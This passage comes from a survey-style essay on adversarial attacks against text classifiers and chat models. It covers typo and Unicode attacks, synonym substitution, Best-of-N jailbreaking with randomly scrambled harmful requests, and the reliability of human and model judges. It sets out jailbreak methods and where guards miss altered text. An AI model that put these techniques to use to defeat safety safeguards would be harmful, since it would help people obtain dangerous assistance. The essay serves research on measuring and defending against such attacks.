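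Gao and colleagues had trained these classifiers themselves. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked commercial services, and ran DeepWordBug on them for comparison. TextBugger ranks sentences and then words, tries five changes to each important word, and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most. Four of the changes alter characters, including look-alikes such as "0" for "o", and the fifth substitutes a word of similar meaning. The attack also stops if the text drifts too far from its original meaning, as measured by a separate language model.

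| Service and task | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextBugger after a spell check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, film reviews | 68.1% | 100% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft, film reviews | 56.3% | 100% | 32.2% |
| IBM, film reviews | 34.5% | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Google, film reviews | 43.6% | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| Perspective, toxic comments | 33.5% | 60.1% | 35.6% |

The table gives attack success rates. TextBugger changed 1.2% to 8.6% of the words on these services, while DeepWordBug changed 10% on all of them. Li and colleagues then asked 297 crowdworkers to label a sample of original and altered texts. The workers gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts, so the services were misclassifying texts that people could still label correctly.

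The last column overstates the protection a spell checker gives, because Li and colleagues ran the check on texts they had already produced against the unprotected services. An attacker who expected the check could rely more on similar words, fewer than 10% of which the checker changed back. The services have also changed since then. Google updated Perspective's model in 2022. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious shortcomings in it, but the benchmark tested meaning, not spelling.

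### Errors that nobody chose

Random typos do little harm to a classifier because most words hardly affect the label. They do more harm to a translation system, which has to use every word. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added errors to transcripts of TED talks without aiming them at any model. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

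One of Belinkov and Bisk's German-to-English systems, Nematus, scored 34.2 on clean text. Swapping two inner letters in every word of four letters or more cut this to 3.4, and replacing one letter in each word with a neighbouring key cut it to 0.6. They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' writing, and substituted them for about 40% of the German words. Nematus scored 10.7 on that text. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the same kind of errors, and Google's spell checker raised the score only to 25.0. In Czech, where one misspelling may have many possible corrections, the spell checker made the translation slightly worse. A German speaker who had never seen the scrambled test sentence translated it without trouble.

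Protection against one kind of error did not extend to another. Belinkov and Bisk built a model that represents each word by the average of its letters' embeddings, which stays the same however the letters are ordered. It scored 34.3 on scrambled French but 4.3 on keyboard typos. Training it on keyboard typos raised its typo score to 29.8, but its score on people's natural mistakes rose only from 12.6 to 13.2. A different model, trained on several kinds of error together, resisted all of them. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) also tested training on a mixture of artificial errors. The training recovered 20% of the BLEU lost to natural errors in Czech and 50% in German, and changed scores on clean text by less than one point. It made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate collection of noisy text.

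### Changes that a reader cannot see

Misspellings are visible, but Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, altered the encoding of a text with little or no change to how it looked on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, offers four ways to do this. An attacker can insert zero-width characters, or replace a letter with a look-alike such as the Cyrillic "А" for the Latin "A". Control characters meant for mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English can make stored letters appear in a different order. Backspace characters can hide extra letters that remain in the stored text.

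The model receives the stored characters, not the displayed text, so each trick affects the tokens differently. A zero-width character inside a word may split it into two shorter words with an unknown token between them. A look-alike character makes the word unknown or gives it a rare embedding. With reordering, the model receives the letters in their stored order, and with deletion, its input includes letters that the person never sees.

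Boucher and colleagues chose the positions by keeping a pool of 32 candidate edits and recombining the best ones over at most ten rounds, using only the model's outputs. They made up to five changes per text, and all eight systems they attacked were vulnerable. Three of the four methods cut the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. The fourth, zero-width characters, had no effect, probably because the classifier's tokeniser discards them. On a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attack produced a label of the attacker's choice up to 80.0% of the time with access to the model's probabilities, and 79.6% with access to only the label, so hiding a classifier's confidence scores is a weak defence.

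Criminals were using zero-width characters before researchers tested them on language models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing campaign in late 2018 in which attackers put these characters inside malicious links to get them past Microsoft's filters for Office 365.

Boucher and colleagues also tested a general defence, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. It stopped every attack that used zero-width characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used look-alikes. But the software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered BLEU on clean sentences by 6.2%. Each trick also has a simpler fix, such as stripping zero-width characters or putting the stored letters into the order shown on screen. Look-alikes are the hardest to fix, because someone has to decide which of Unicode's many characters count as the same letter.

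### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Defences got little attention in these years. Of the 47 papers on adversarial text that Wang and colleagues had collected by late 2019, only one specialised in defence. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) presented one of the more carefully tested defences. It placed a word-recognition model in front of the classifier to guess the intended words and pass them on.

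The recogniser receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input. It also uses the rest of the sentence as context. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to restore film reviews that they had corrupted by swapping, dropping, adding and mistyping letters. When the recogniser can't identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to another recogniser trained on more text, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

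Without the recogniser, one well-chosen character edit lowered the accuracy of Google's widely used language model BERT from 90.3% to 45.8% when classifying reviews as positive or negative. Two edits lowered it to 24.6%. Adversarial training raised accuracy after one edit only to 47.0%, because the model did not learn to handle misspellings of new words. An ordinary spell checker raised it to 67.0%. The recogniser with the neutral-word fallback raised it to 75.0%, and accuracy was still 68.0% after two edits.

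The most accurate recogniser did not protect the classifier best. The recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong with the larger model as its fallback and 10.6% with the neutral word, but the classifier's accuracy under attack was two points lower with the larger model. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity, the number of different inputs that reach the classifier divided by the number of misspellings tried. If a hundred misspellings of a word come out as a hundred different strings, the attacker has a hundred chances to find one that the classifier gets wrong, but only one chance if they all come out as the neutral word "a". Robust encodings, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, build on the same idea.

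Sensitivity also explains why BERT, the best model on clean text, lost 44 points from one edit when a plain word-level model lost only 21. The word-level model turns most misspellings into the same unknown token, while BERT splits each of them into different pieces, which gives an attacker many more inputs to choose from.

The protection has clear limits. The attacker could change only the inner letters of longer words, which suits a recogniser that relies on first and last letters, and the tests used the same four kinds of error as the training. The recogniser also lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text. Accuracy fell by two points on film reviews and from 89% to 84% on paraphrase detection, the latter partly because the recogniser changed names that were already right.

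### Thousands of random tries against a chat model

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled some of the letters in a harmful request, changed capitals at random and altered a few characters, all lightly enough to keep it readable. They sent the result to a chat model and had a judge model grade the answer. If the attempt failed, the program made new random changes to the request and tried again, up to 10,000 times. The attack doesn't look for the important words, use gradients or probabilities, or use earlier failures to choose later changes.

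The attack succeeded on 89% of the 159 requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sent once and unaltered, the requests succeeded 0.6% of the time on Sonnet and never on Gemini. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged response by hand, although they counted relevant but incomplete information as a success. With GPT-4o, 100 tries per request were enough to succeed on about half of them, at a cost of $9.

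Since a chat model's answers vary, some of this success could come from asking many times. To check, Hughes and colleagues also repeated the unaltered requests 500 times. The altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often, depending on the model. But the successful prompts did not work reliably when sent again: Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked on which requests. DeepWordBug depended on misspelling the right words, whereas this attack seems to depend on how many different inputs it can draw, which is what sensitivity measures.

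An attack that rarely works on a single try can be likely to work at least once over many tries. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the tries are independent. The chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 10,000 tries, that chance exceeds 99.99%.

The published results rise much more slowly than that. Sonnet's success rate was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. If every request were equally easy to break, 41% after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.53% per try, and 1,000 tries would break 99.5% of the requests. The main reason for the slower rise is surely that some requests are harder to break than others. Requests that took many tries on one model usually took many on the others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. If half of the requests had a 0.2% chance per try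 and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.1%, but 1,000 tries would break only 43% of all requests, and no number of tries could break more than half.

Attempts at the same request may also depend on one another. A provider can suspend an account after a run of refusals, and a model set to always choose the most likely word will mostly repeat itself when it gets the same text. The random changes to the text largely make up for this second problem. When models always chose the most likely word, success rates on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

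Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the slower growth well. If ASR is the attack success rate after N tries, then

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. A curve through Sonnet's rates at 100 and 10,000 tries has b ≈ 0.28, so every tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log(ASR). The same curve gives 75% at 6,000 tries, close to the 74% that Hughes and colleagues report. They fitted curves to the first 1,000 tries and predicted text success rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, usually guessing too low where the final rate was high.

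The formula implies that enough tries will break any request, but I would not extrapolate it that far. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other work from 2026 had reported that growth becomes exponential at very large N, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets. It also finds that an attacker can save computation by sampling several answers to each altered prompt, whereas Hughes and colleagues had seen no benefit. Developers can still use such curves to estimate from a small test how often an attacker with more tries would succeed, provided they do not extrapolate far beyond the data.

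The models Hughes and colleagues attacked all date from 2024, so the attacks' success rates are no guide to current services. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) offers better evidence of whether newer models can follow heavily altered text. It tested models on ordinary benchmark questions under a range of jailbreaks, 19 of which put the text into a cipher. Having the model write out the decoded question before answering helped most with the ciphers. A model that can work through a cipher is unlikely to have trouble reading scrambled letters.

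### When the chat model reads better than its guard

Large chat models now read through typos well. Belinkov and Bisk would have considered this a success, and it would count as robustness on the tasks of 2017. In a jailbreak, the same ability helps the attacker, because a model must be able to read a scrambled request to answer it.

Someone attacking Perspective needed the classifier to miss an insult that a human reader would catch. When a guard classifier protects a chat model, the attacker similarly needs text that the guard misclassifies but the chat model, now in the human reader's role, can interpret. Improving only the chat model widens the gap between what the two can interpret. Even without a guard, a chat model can interpret altered text that its safety training doesn't cover, a case of the mismatched generalisation that *Jailbroken* describes.

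The size of the gap is harder to establish for actual guards. Best-of-N reached 67% on Cygnet, a commercial system that combines specially trained internal safeguards with other, undisclosed defences, but only after Hughes and colleagues tuned the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. For Gemini, they switched off the optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Neither result isolates how well a guard handles altered text. The claim that small guards miss altered text that large models can interpret is therefore mainly an inference from toxicity classifiers, the most similar older systems. I think the inference is strong for word-level guards but weaker for guards built on recent language models, which may handle typos perfectly well. A developer can test this for a given guard and model by sending both the same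 altered requests.

Text normalisation, which converts odd characters and spellings to standard ones, carries over most directly from the older work. Stripping zero-width characters and resolving reordered text takes almost no computation, but removing zero-width characters can damage legitimate text because Persian and several Indian scripts use them in ordinary spelling. Correcting misspellings is riskier for a chat model than for a review classifier, because users paste in program code, chemical names and foreign words, and a recogniser may alter these as one altered names in the work of Pruthi and colleagues.

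It also matters whether the chat model gets the cleaned text or only the guard does. If only the guard does, the attacker can still try thousands of different inputs on the chat model. Cleaning the text for both models turns many of the random variants into the same string. With perfect normalisation, a Best-of-N attacker could only repeat the same prompt, which worked far less often. SmoothLLM is a defence that does nearly the opposite, adding its own random character changes to a prompt.

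Another option is to reject garbled text. *LIAR* (2024) observes that people can easily spot Best-of-N prompts and that a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, can stop them. However, the filter will also block some honest users who type badly or write in an uncommon language. Attackers can also switch to fluent wording, and neither this filter nor normalisation helps against that.

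A guard as capable as the chat model would close the reading gap, but the provider would have to pay to run a second large model on every message. This costs less if the guard returns only a verdict, because it then generates far less text than a model that writes an answer. The cipher results suggest that the guard should sometimes write out a decoded version first, which reduces the saving and makes the user wait longer. A smaller guard that checks the chat model's answers avoids part of the problem, since the answer to a scrambled question is often in plain English, but an attacker can ask for a disguised answer too. Reading well also doesn't make a guard safe from adaptive attacks, which are tuned against the guard itself.

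In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues also suggested temporarily blocking users after repeated failures. This is well suited to stopping Best-of-N, because thousands of garbled requests from one account are easy to notice. It would also lock out some people whose harmless questions a model keeps refusing, and attackers can open more accounts. They may not need many. Hughes and colleagues tried adding, before each altered request, a long series of example conversations in which the assistant complied with harmful requests. This reduced the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

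## Human checks of synonym attacks and of jailbreak scores

People can understand a misspelled insult, so the crowdworkers who labelled TextBugger's altered texts mostly gave the expected answers. Replacing whole words is more likely to change the meaning. If an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling" in a film review, a classifier that then changes its verdict has made no error. Researchers who built word-replacement attacks between 2018 and 2020 reported high success rates and backed them with small studies of human readers. When others examined the altered texts more closely, most of the reported successes no longer counted. Jailbreak research has since had the same problem, except that people now have to check the model's response instead of the attacker's input.

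### How TextFooler chooses its words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, the best-known synonym attack. It is a black-box attack that needs the classifier's confidence scores.

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how far the score for the correct label falls. If the deletion alone changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by this total and drop common function words such as "the".
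2. For the highest-ranked word, collect the 50 nearest words in a set of embeddings that its makers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the result with the text before the swap, using a sentence encoder (a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings). Discard candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.
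5. If any surviving candidate changes the classifier's label, keep the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and move to the next word.

On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in an average review of 215 words. On MR, a collection of single-sentence film reviews of about 20 words each, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, but the attack had to change 16.7% of the words. Much of the drop depended on the ranking in the first step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions, accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%.

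They also had human judges assess 200 altered texts, with two native English speakers completing each task. Half were MR reviews altered to fool an older kind of network, and half were sentence pairs altered to fool BERT about whether the first sentence implies the second. The judges' labels for the altered and original texts agreed 92% of the time on the reviews and 85% on the sentence pairs. The judges also rated whether each altered text was similar to its original, with "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs. None of these texts came from the attack on BERT with IMDB reviews, which produced the figures above.

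The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) kept a pool of 60 altered versions of a text and recombined the most promising ones for up to 20 rounds. It succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues interpreted the average rating of 2.23 as a small difference, although the midpoint of the scale is 2.5.

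*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to propose replacements that suit the surrounding words. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing only 4.4% of the words. Human accuracy on a sample of reviews was 91% for the originals and 85% for the altered versions. But on sentence pairs it fell from 90% to 70%, so many of the texts that fooled the classifier also fooled people. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledged that BERT sometimes proposes antonyms or unrelated words.

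### What closer reading found

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers each original text beside its altered version, with the differences highlighted. Ten workers per example rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues 2.70, where 4 meant "agree". One TextFooler example turned a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in half of TextFooler's texts. When workers saw altered and real sentences mixed together, they told them apart 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

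Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules until workers agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set a minimum of 0.98 for whole texts, and rejected any swap the grammar checker flagged. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews and from 86.6% to 10.6% on the one-sentence reviews. The word-similarity rule mattered most. Without it, the success rate on IMDB rose to 87.1%, while dropping the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%.

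The same experiments showed that TextFooler had appeared to be a better attack than its predecessor only because its search followed looser rules. When both searches had to follow the same rules, the older one succeeded slightly more often, though it used over forty times as many queries.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) traced what the original rules let through to the candidate words. Of 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from the dictionary-like database WordNet, only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in some other sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". Word embeddings gave worse candidates. Of the 30 nearest neighbours of a word that TextFooler had replaced, on average 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01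 were synonyms in the wrong sense, and 27.22 had no relation to the word that WordNet records. WordNet is a strict standard, and a human reader would accept some of those 27, but surely not most.

The later filters did not make up for this. Chiang and Lee found that the sentence encoder gave about the same similarity score whether they replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, because the original and altered texts still shared nearly all their words. They also corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence in grammatical sentences, but the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had used reported only 0.97 errors. The tightened version of TextFooler therefore made more grammatical mistakes than the zero officially counted, and even its 13.9% may be somewhat generous.

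Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found another flaw in TextFooler's fourth step. It compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. They reran the attack with the same thresholds but compared every version with the original. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. They also found that TextFooler's replacement words were rare. In the news classifier's training data, the median replacement appeared 18 times and the median original word 736 times, so some of the classifier's errors came from words that were scarce in its training data.

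Their most quoted result is that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. The figure comes from a calculation and not from people reading whole texts. Workers saw single swaps, each with a few words of context, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the meaning survived. Hauser and colleagues counted a swap as valid if its average rating was above 5, "somewhat agree", and an attack as valid only if every one of its swaps was. If a share q of swaps is valid and p(i) is the probability that an attack makes i swaps, then

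share of valid attacks ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

For TextFooler, 24% of swaps passed. At that rate, an attack with two swaps has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over all attacks, the chance was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack, and about 1% for BAE, a similar attack that also uses BERT.

The formula treats swaps in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of the share of valid attacks too high, partly because readers are less forgiving of a text with several changes. The estimate could also be too low if some texts are full of words with good synonyms and others have none, because valid swaps would then cluster in the same attacks. In the extreme case, where each attack's swaps are either all good or all bad, 24% of attacks would be valid.

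The human check for AdvGLUE, a benchmark introduced in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), tested whether altered texts kept their original labels rather than their meaning. The benchmark used TextFooler and other attacks on five language tasks. To be included, an altered text had to fool two other models as well as the one it was built for, and a word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. Five trained crowdworkers then labelled the text, and at least four had to choose the original label. TextFooler's success rate on sentences from film reviews fell from 95.4% before filtering to 9.0% afterwards.

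The abstract of the AdvGLUE paper overstates the case when it attributes the loss of around 90% of examples to altered meanings and misled annotators. The paper's breakdown shows that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, and some of those may have been valid, since an altered text can be valid even if it fools only one model. Crowdworkers disagreed with one another about 30% to 40% of the texts that reached them and settled on a different label for another 20% to 30%. So roughly half of the texts that people read were invalid, even though they had already passed the limit on changed words.

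The texts that passed every filter still lowered accuracy. DeBERTa, a model not used to select them, scored 96.3% on ordinary film-review sentences and 57.9% on AdvGLUE's version, which also includes added distractions and hand-written cases. Synonym attacks had exposed a real weakness, but a much smaller one than their success rates implied.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What each rater saw | What the rater decided | Result for TextFooler |
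|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | A whole text | Its label | 92% agreement with the original on short film reviews |
| Morris and colleagues | Both versions, differences highlighted | Whether the changes preserved the meaning | Average of 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | One swap in a short fragment | Whether the change preserved the meaning | 24% of swaps valid, so about 4% of attacks |
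| Wang, Xu and colleagues | A whole text that had passed automatic filters | Its label | Success of 95.4% before all filters, 9.0% after |

The disagreement comes partly from how the question was worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, and Jin and colleagues and Alzantot and colleagues had asked about similarity. Hauser and colleagues add that someone comparing two long documents may not bother with the details, so they showed only the fragment that had changed. Crowdworkers can also be careless. In the first trial by Hauser's team, a surprising number agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so the team added clearer instructions and test questions.

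Whether a human check judges the whole text or each swap matters at least as much. A long review can contain several poor swaps and still be obviously negative. Alzantot and colleagues' attack, for example, changed "kids" to "youngsters" and "terrible" to "horrific" in a complaint about a film, which made the wording worse but left the review clearly negative. That attack is valid by the usual definition of an adversarial example, but it could easily fail a test that requires every swap to preserve the meaning exactly. When the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a single word can change the answer, so the stricter test is closer to the right one. Jin and colleagues point out, for example, that "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid, but "a girl is running" does not.

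The results also depend on the threshold. An average similarity of 0.91 can include many individual failures, while under a rule that every swap must score above 5 out of 7, one mediocre swap makes the whole attack a failure. Hauser and colleagues point out that Morris and colleagues' tightened rules also rejected some good swaps.

So the 92% and the 4% measure different things. None of the four studies measured how often careful readers would still give those particular altered reviews their original label, which is what a user of the IMDB result would most want to know. That rate is probably well below 92% and well above 4%.

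Suppose an attack changes the classifier's label on 90 of 100 correctly classified texts, and readers accept 10% of those 90 altered texts as valid. The valid success rate is then 0.90 × 0.10 = 9%, so robust accuracy on the 100 texts is at most 91%. The uncorrected success rate would imply 10% or less. Robust accuracy could be below 91%, because a more careful search might have found valid changes for some of the 81 texts whose alterations readers rejected.

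Any attack of this kind is likely to produce many invalid examples. The search tries dozens of candidates and keeps whichever one moves the classifier's score most, and the surest way to move a good classifier's score is to change what the text means. Only the similarity filters can reject such changes, and the harder the attack searches, the more often it will find one that they wrongly accept.

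### When a jailbreak produces nothing useful

A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to keep the original request's meaning, so people check the response instead. It must give the requested help in enough detail to be useful.

Many early jailbreak experiments counted any response without a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology, as a success, so rambling, changes of subject and vague generalities all passed. In Tan and colleagues' tests, this method put GCG's success rate on a small Qwen model about 30 points above a judge model's figure.

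*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) began with a published attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 and printed the promising start of a reply to a request about explosives. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they got full responses that were generally vacuous or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives. They found the same problem with several other well-known jailbreaks.

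They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 313 harmful requests and a scoring method in which a language model grades each response. The grader decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response that doesn't refuse but rates only 2 out of 5 on both scales gets 0.25. A search for refusal phrases would have counted it as a full success.

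Souly and colleagues hired five labellers to rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, then compared scoring methods with the median human rating of each response. They included Dolphin, a model whose safeguards had been removed through training, because the jailbreaks rarely worked on the other three models they attacked and the test needed some harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores based on refusal phrases averaged 0.48 above the human ratings, and scores from a prompt asking GPT-4 to rate harmfulness averaged 0.21 above. StrongREJECT's grader and a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, were each off by only 0.01 on average.

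Checking for refusal phrases also ranked the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking of the 17 jailbreaks had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so jailbreaks that scored higher by this method tended to be worse in human judgment. StrongREJECT's grader reached 0.85. Exaggerating every score equally would have preserved comparisons between attacks, but this method's errors steered researchers towards the wrong attacks.

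Souly and colleagues explain the reversal by the loss of capability that jailbreaking tends to cause. The disguises that get past a model's safety training often make its answers worse too, and two experiments that isolated this effect both showed a significant loss. For example, a request in an obscure language or a cipher may avoid a refusal because the model handles that language or cipher poorly, which also limits how well it can answer. This finding concerns models from 2023 and early 2024. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the strongest newer models keep their abilities when jailbroken, so empty answers should account for less of the reported success on those models.

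### Judge models err in both directions

Human checks of synonym attacks could only lower the reported success rates, because they covered only examples that the attackers had already counted as successes. Jailbreak scoring methods can also miss real harm. Some researchers had used OpenAI's moderation service, a filter for offensive and dangerous text, as a judge. In Souly and colleagues' comparison, it scored responses an average of 0.16 lower than people did on a scale from 0 to 1. On responses that people rated above zero, its average error was 0.76. Calm, well-organised instructions can be very harmful without containing a word that sounds toxic.

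A grader's average error can be near zero even if it scores some responses too high and others too low. StrongREJECT's grader differed from the human rating by 0.08 on a typical response, but by 0.20 on responses with at least some harmful content. The overall figure was low because most responses in the sample were worthless to an attacker and easy to grade.

How much these errors distort a success rate depends on the true rate. Let s be the true rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then

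measured rate = s·t + (1 − s)·f

A judge with t = 90% and f = 5% flags 90% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones. If an attack truly succeeds 80% of the time, the measured success rate is 73%, a little too low. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If a defence cuts true success to 0.5%, the measured rate would be 5.4%. Against strong defences, most of the measured successes would therefore be the judge's mistakes, and a fourfold difference in true success rates would look like noise.

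Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that attacks that make many attempts gain the most from false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, an attack that never works has about a 40% chance of at least one "success" in 50 attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the limit in Best-of-N, a false success would be almost certain, so it mattered that Hughes and colleagues read every flagged response. TextFooler's bad synonyms arose in the same way, because a long search against an imperfect check finds the check's mistakes.

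Judges are also biased towards some attacks and models. Beyer and colleagues ran HarmBench's classifier and a small version of StrongREJECT's grader on more than five million responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, even though all four models derived from the same original. A new defence may change the style of a model's answers so much that they no longer resemble the judge's training data. The defence can then look better or worse than it is, even if the model gives as much harmful help as before.

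Some noise also arises before any response is judged. Common test sets contain 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a rival attack that scores 55% on the same number of requests may be no better. Small software choices also affect the score. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama model and got success rates from 71% to 85% just by varying details such as the chat format and numerical precision, using only settings that a careful researcher might have picked.

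They also give reasons not to worry too much. Small test sets are cheap, and they are enough when an attack works nearly always or hardly ever. Image generation advanced quickly even though its measures match human perception poorly. These are fair arguments about large effects, but they give little support to claims that one jailbreak or defence beats another by a few points.

Judges have improved, but not enough to settle such claims. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on two collections of responses. A newer judge called JADES did best on both. On the first collection, StrongREJECT's grader agreed with people on 89.5% of responses and HarmBench's classifier on 88.3%, so each was wrong about one response in nine or ten. The second collection leaves out refusals, which are easy to grade, and has more borderline answers.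 StrongREJECT's accuracy rose to 93.0% there, but only because one kind of answer was far more common than the other. Its F1 score, which drops when a judge misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones, fell from 89.8% to 85.0%.

Human labels are also limited by what the labellers know. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well in under an hour, which made the responses easy to check and safe to publish. But an ordinary labeller can't tell whether detailed instructions in chemistry or biology would work, and neither can a grader that scores how convincing they sound. Both would give a high score to a fluent answer containing an error that makes the instructions fail. For the most dangerous subjects, measuring a success rate requires experts to read the answers.

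Beyer and colleagues recommend that every paper on a new attack or defence check its judge by hand on about 100 responses. This takes little effort and catches gross failures, but reading only the responses that the judge flagged reveals false alarms and no misses. Misses are also harder to find. With the judge described above and a true success rate of 5%, only about one unflagged response in 180 would be a missed success, so a sample of 100 unflagged responses would often contain none. Researchers are more likely to find misses if they read the unflagged responses that a second judge flagged.

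As with synonym attacks, a jailbreak success rate means little until people have read a sample of what the attack produced, including responses the judge marked as failures as well as those it marked as successes. When the judge counts an empty answer as a success, the error mostly misleads the researchers who publish the result, since an attacker can see that the answer is empty and try again. Missing a real success is worse for a developer, who may release a model believing that an attack failed when the attacker already has a usable answer.

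## Transfer experiments between models

Researchers speak of transfer when an attack succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on, but they use the word for four different things:

- An exact string. The attacker sends the new model the same characters that worked on the old one, such as an altered review or an adversarial suffix.
- A strategy. The attacker reuses an idea, such as a role-play scenario or a list of risky synonyms, on new text. A template, which is a fixed wording with a slot for the request, is a strategy that needs almost no work to reuse.
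- A search algorithm. The attacker runs the same program on the new model and gets new strings.
- A practice copy. The attacker trains a model to imitate the target, attacks the copy, and sends the results to the target.

An attack can transfer between models in one way but not in another. Jia and Liang's ADDSENT strategy lowered the scores of all sixteen reading models they tested, while the word strings that ADDANY tuned against one model lowered other models' scores much less.

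### Altered texts sent to other classifiers

TextFooler shows the same contrast between an algorithm and its output. Jin and colleagues took altered texts that fooled one model and tested them on two others trained for the same task. For film reviews, the models were BERT and two simpler ones, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, they were BERT and the older InferSent and ESIM.

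| Target model | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy when attacked directly | Accuracy on texts made to fool each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: convolutional network | 89.2% | 0.0% | 74.9%, 84.1% |
| Film reviews: LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 84.9%, 85.1% |
| Film reviews: BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 87.9%, 90.2% |
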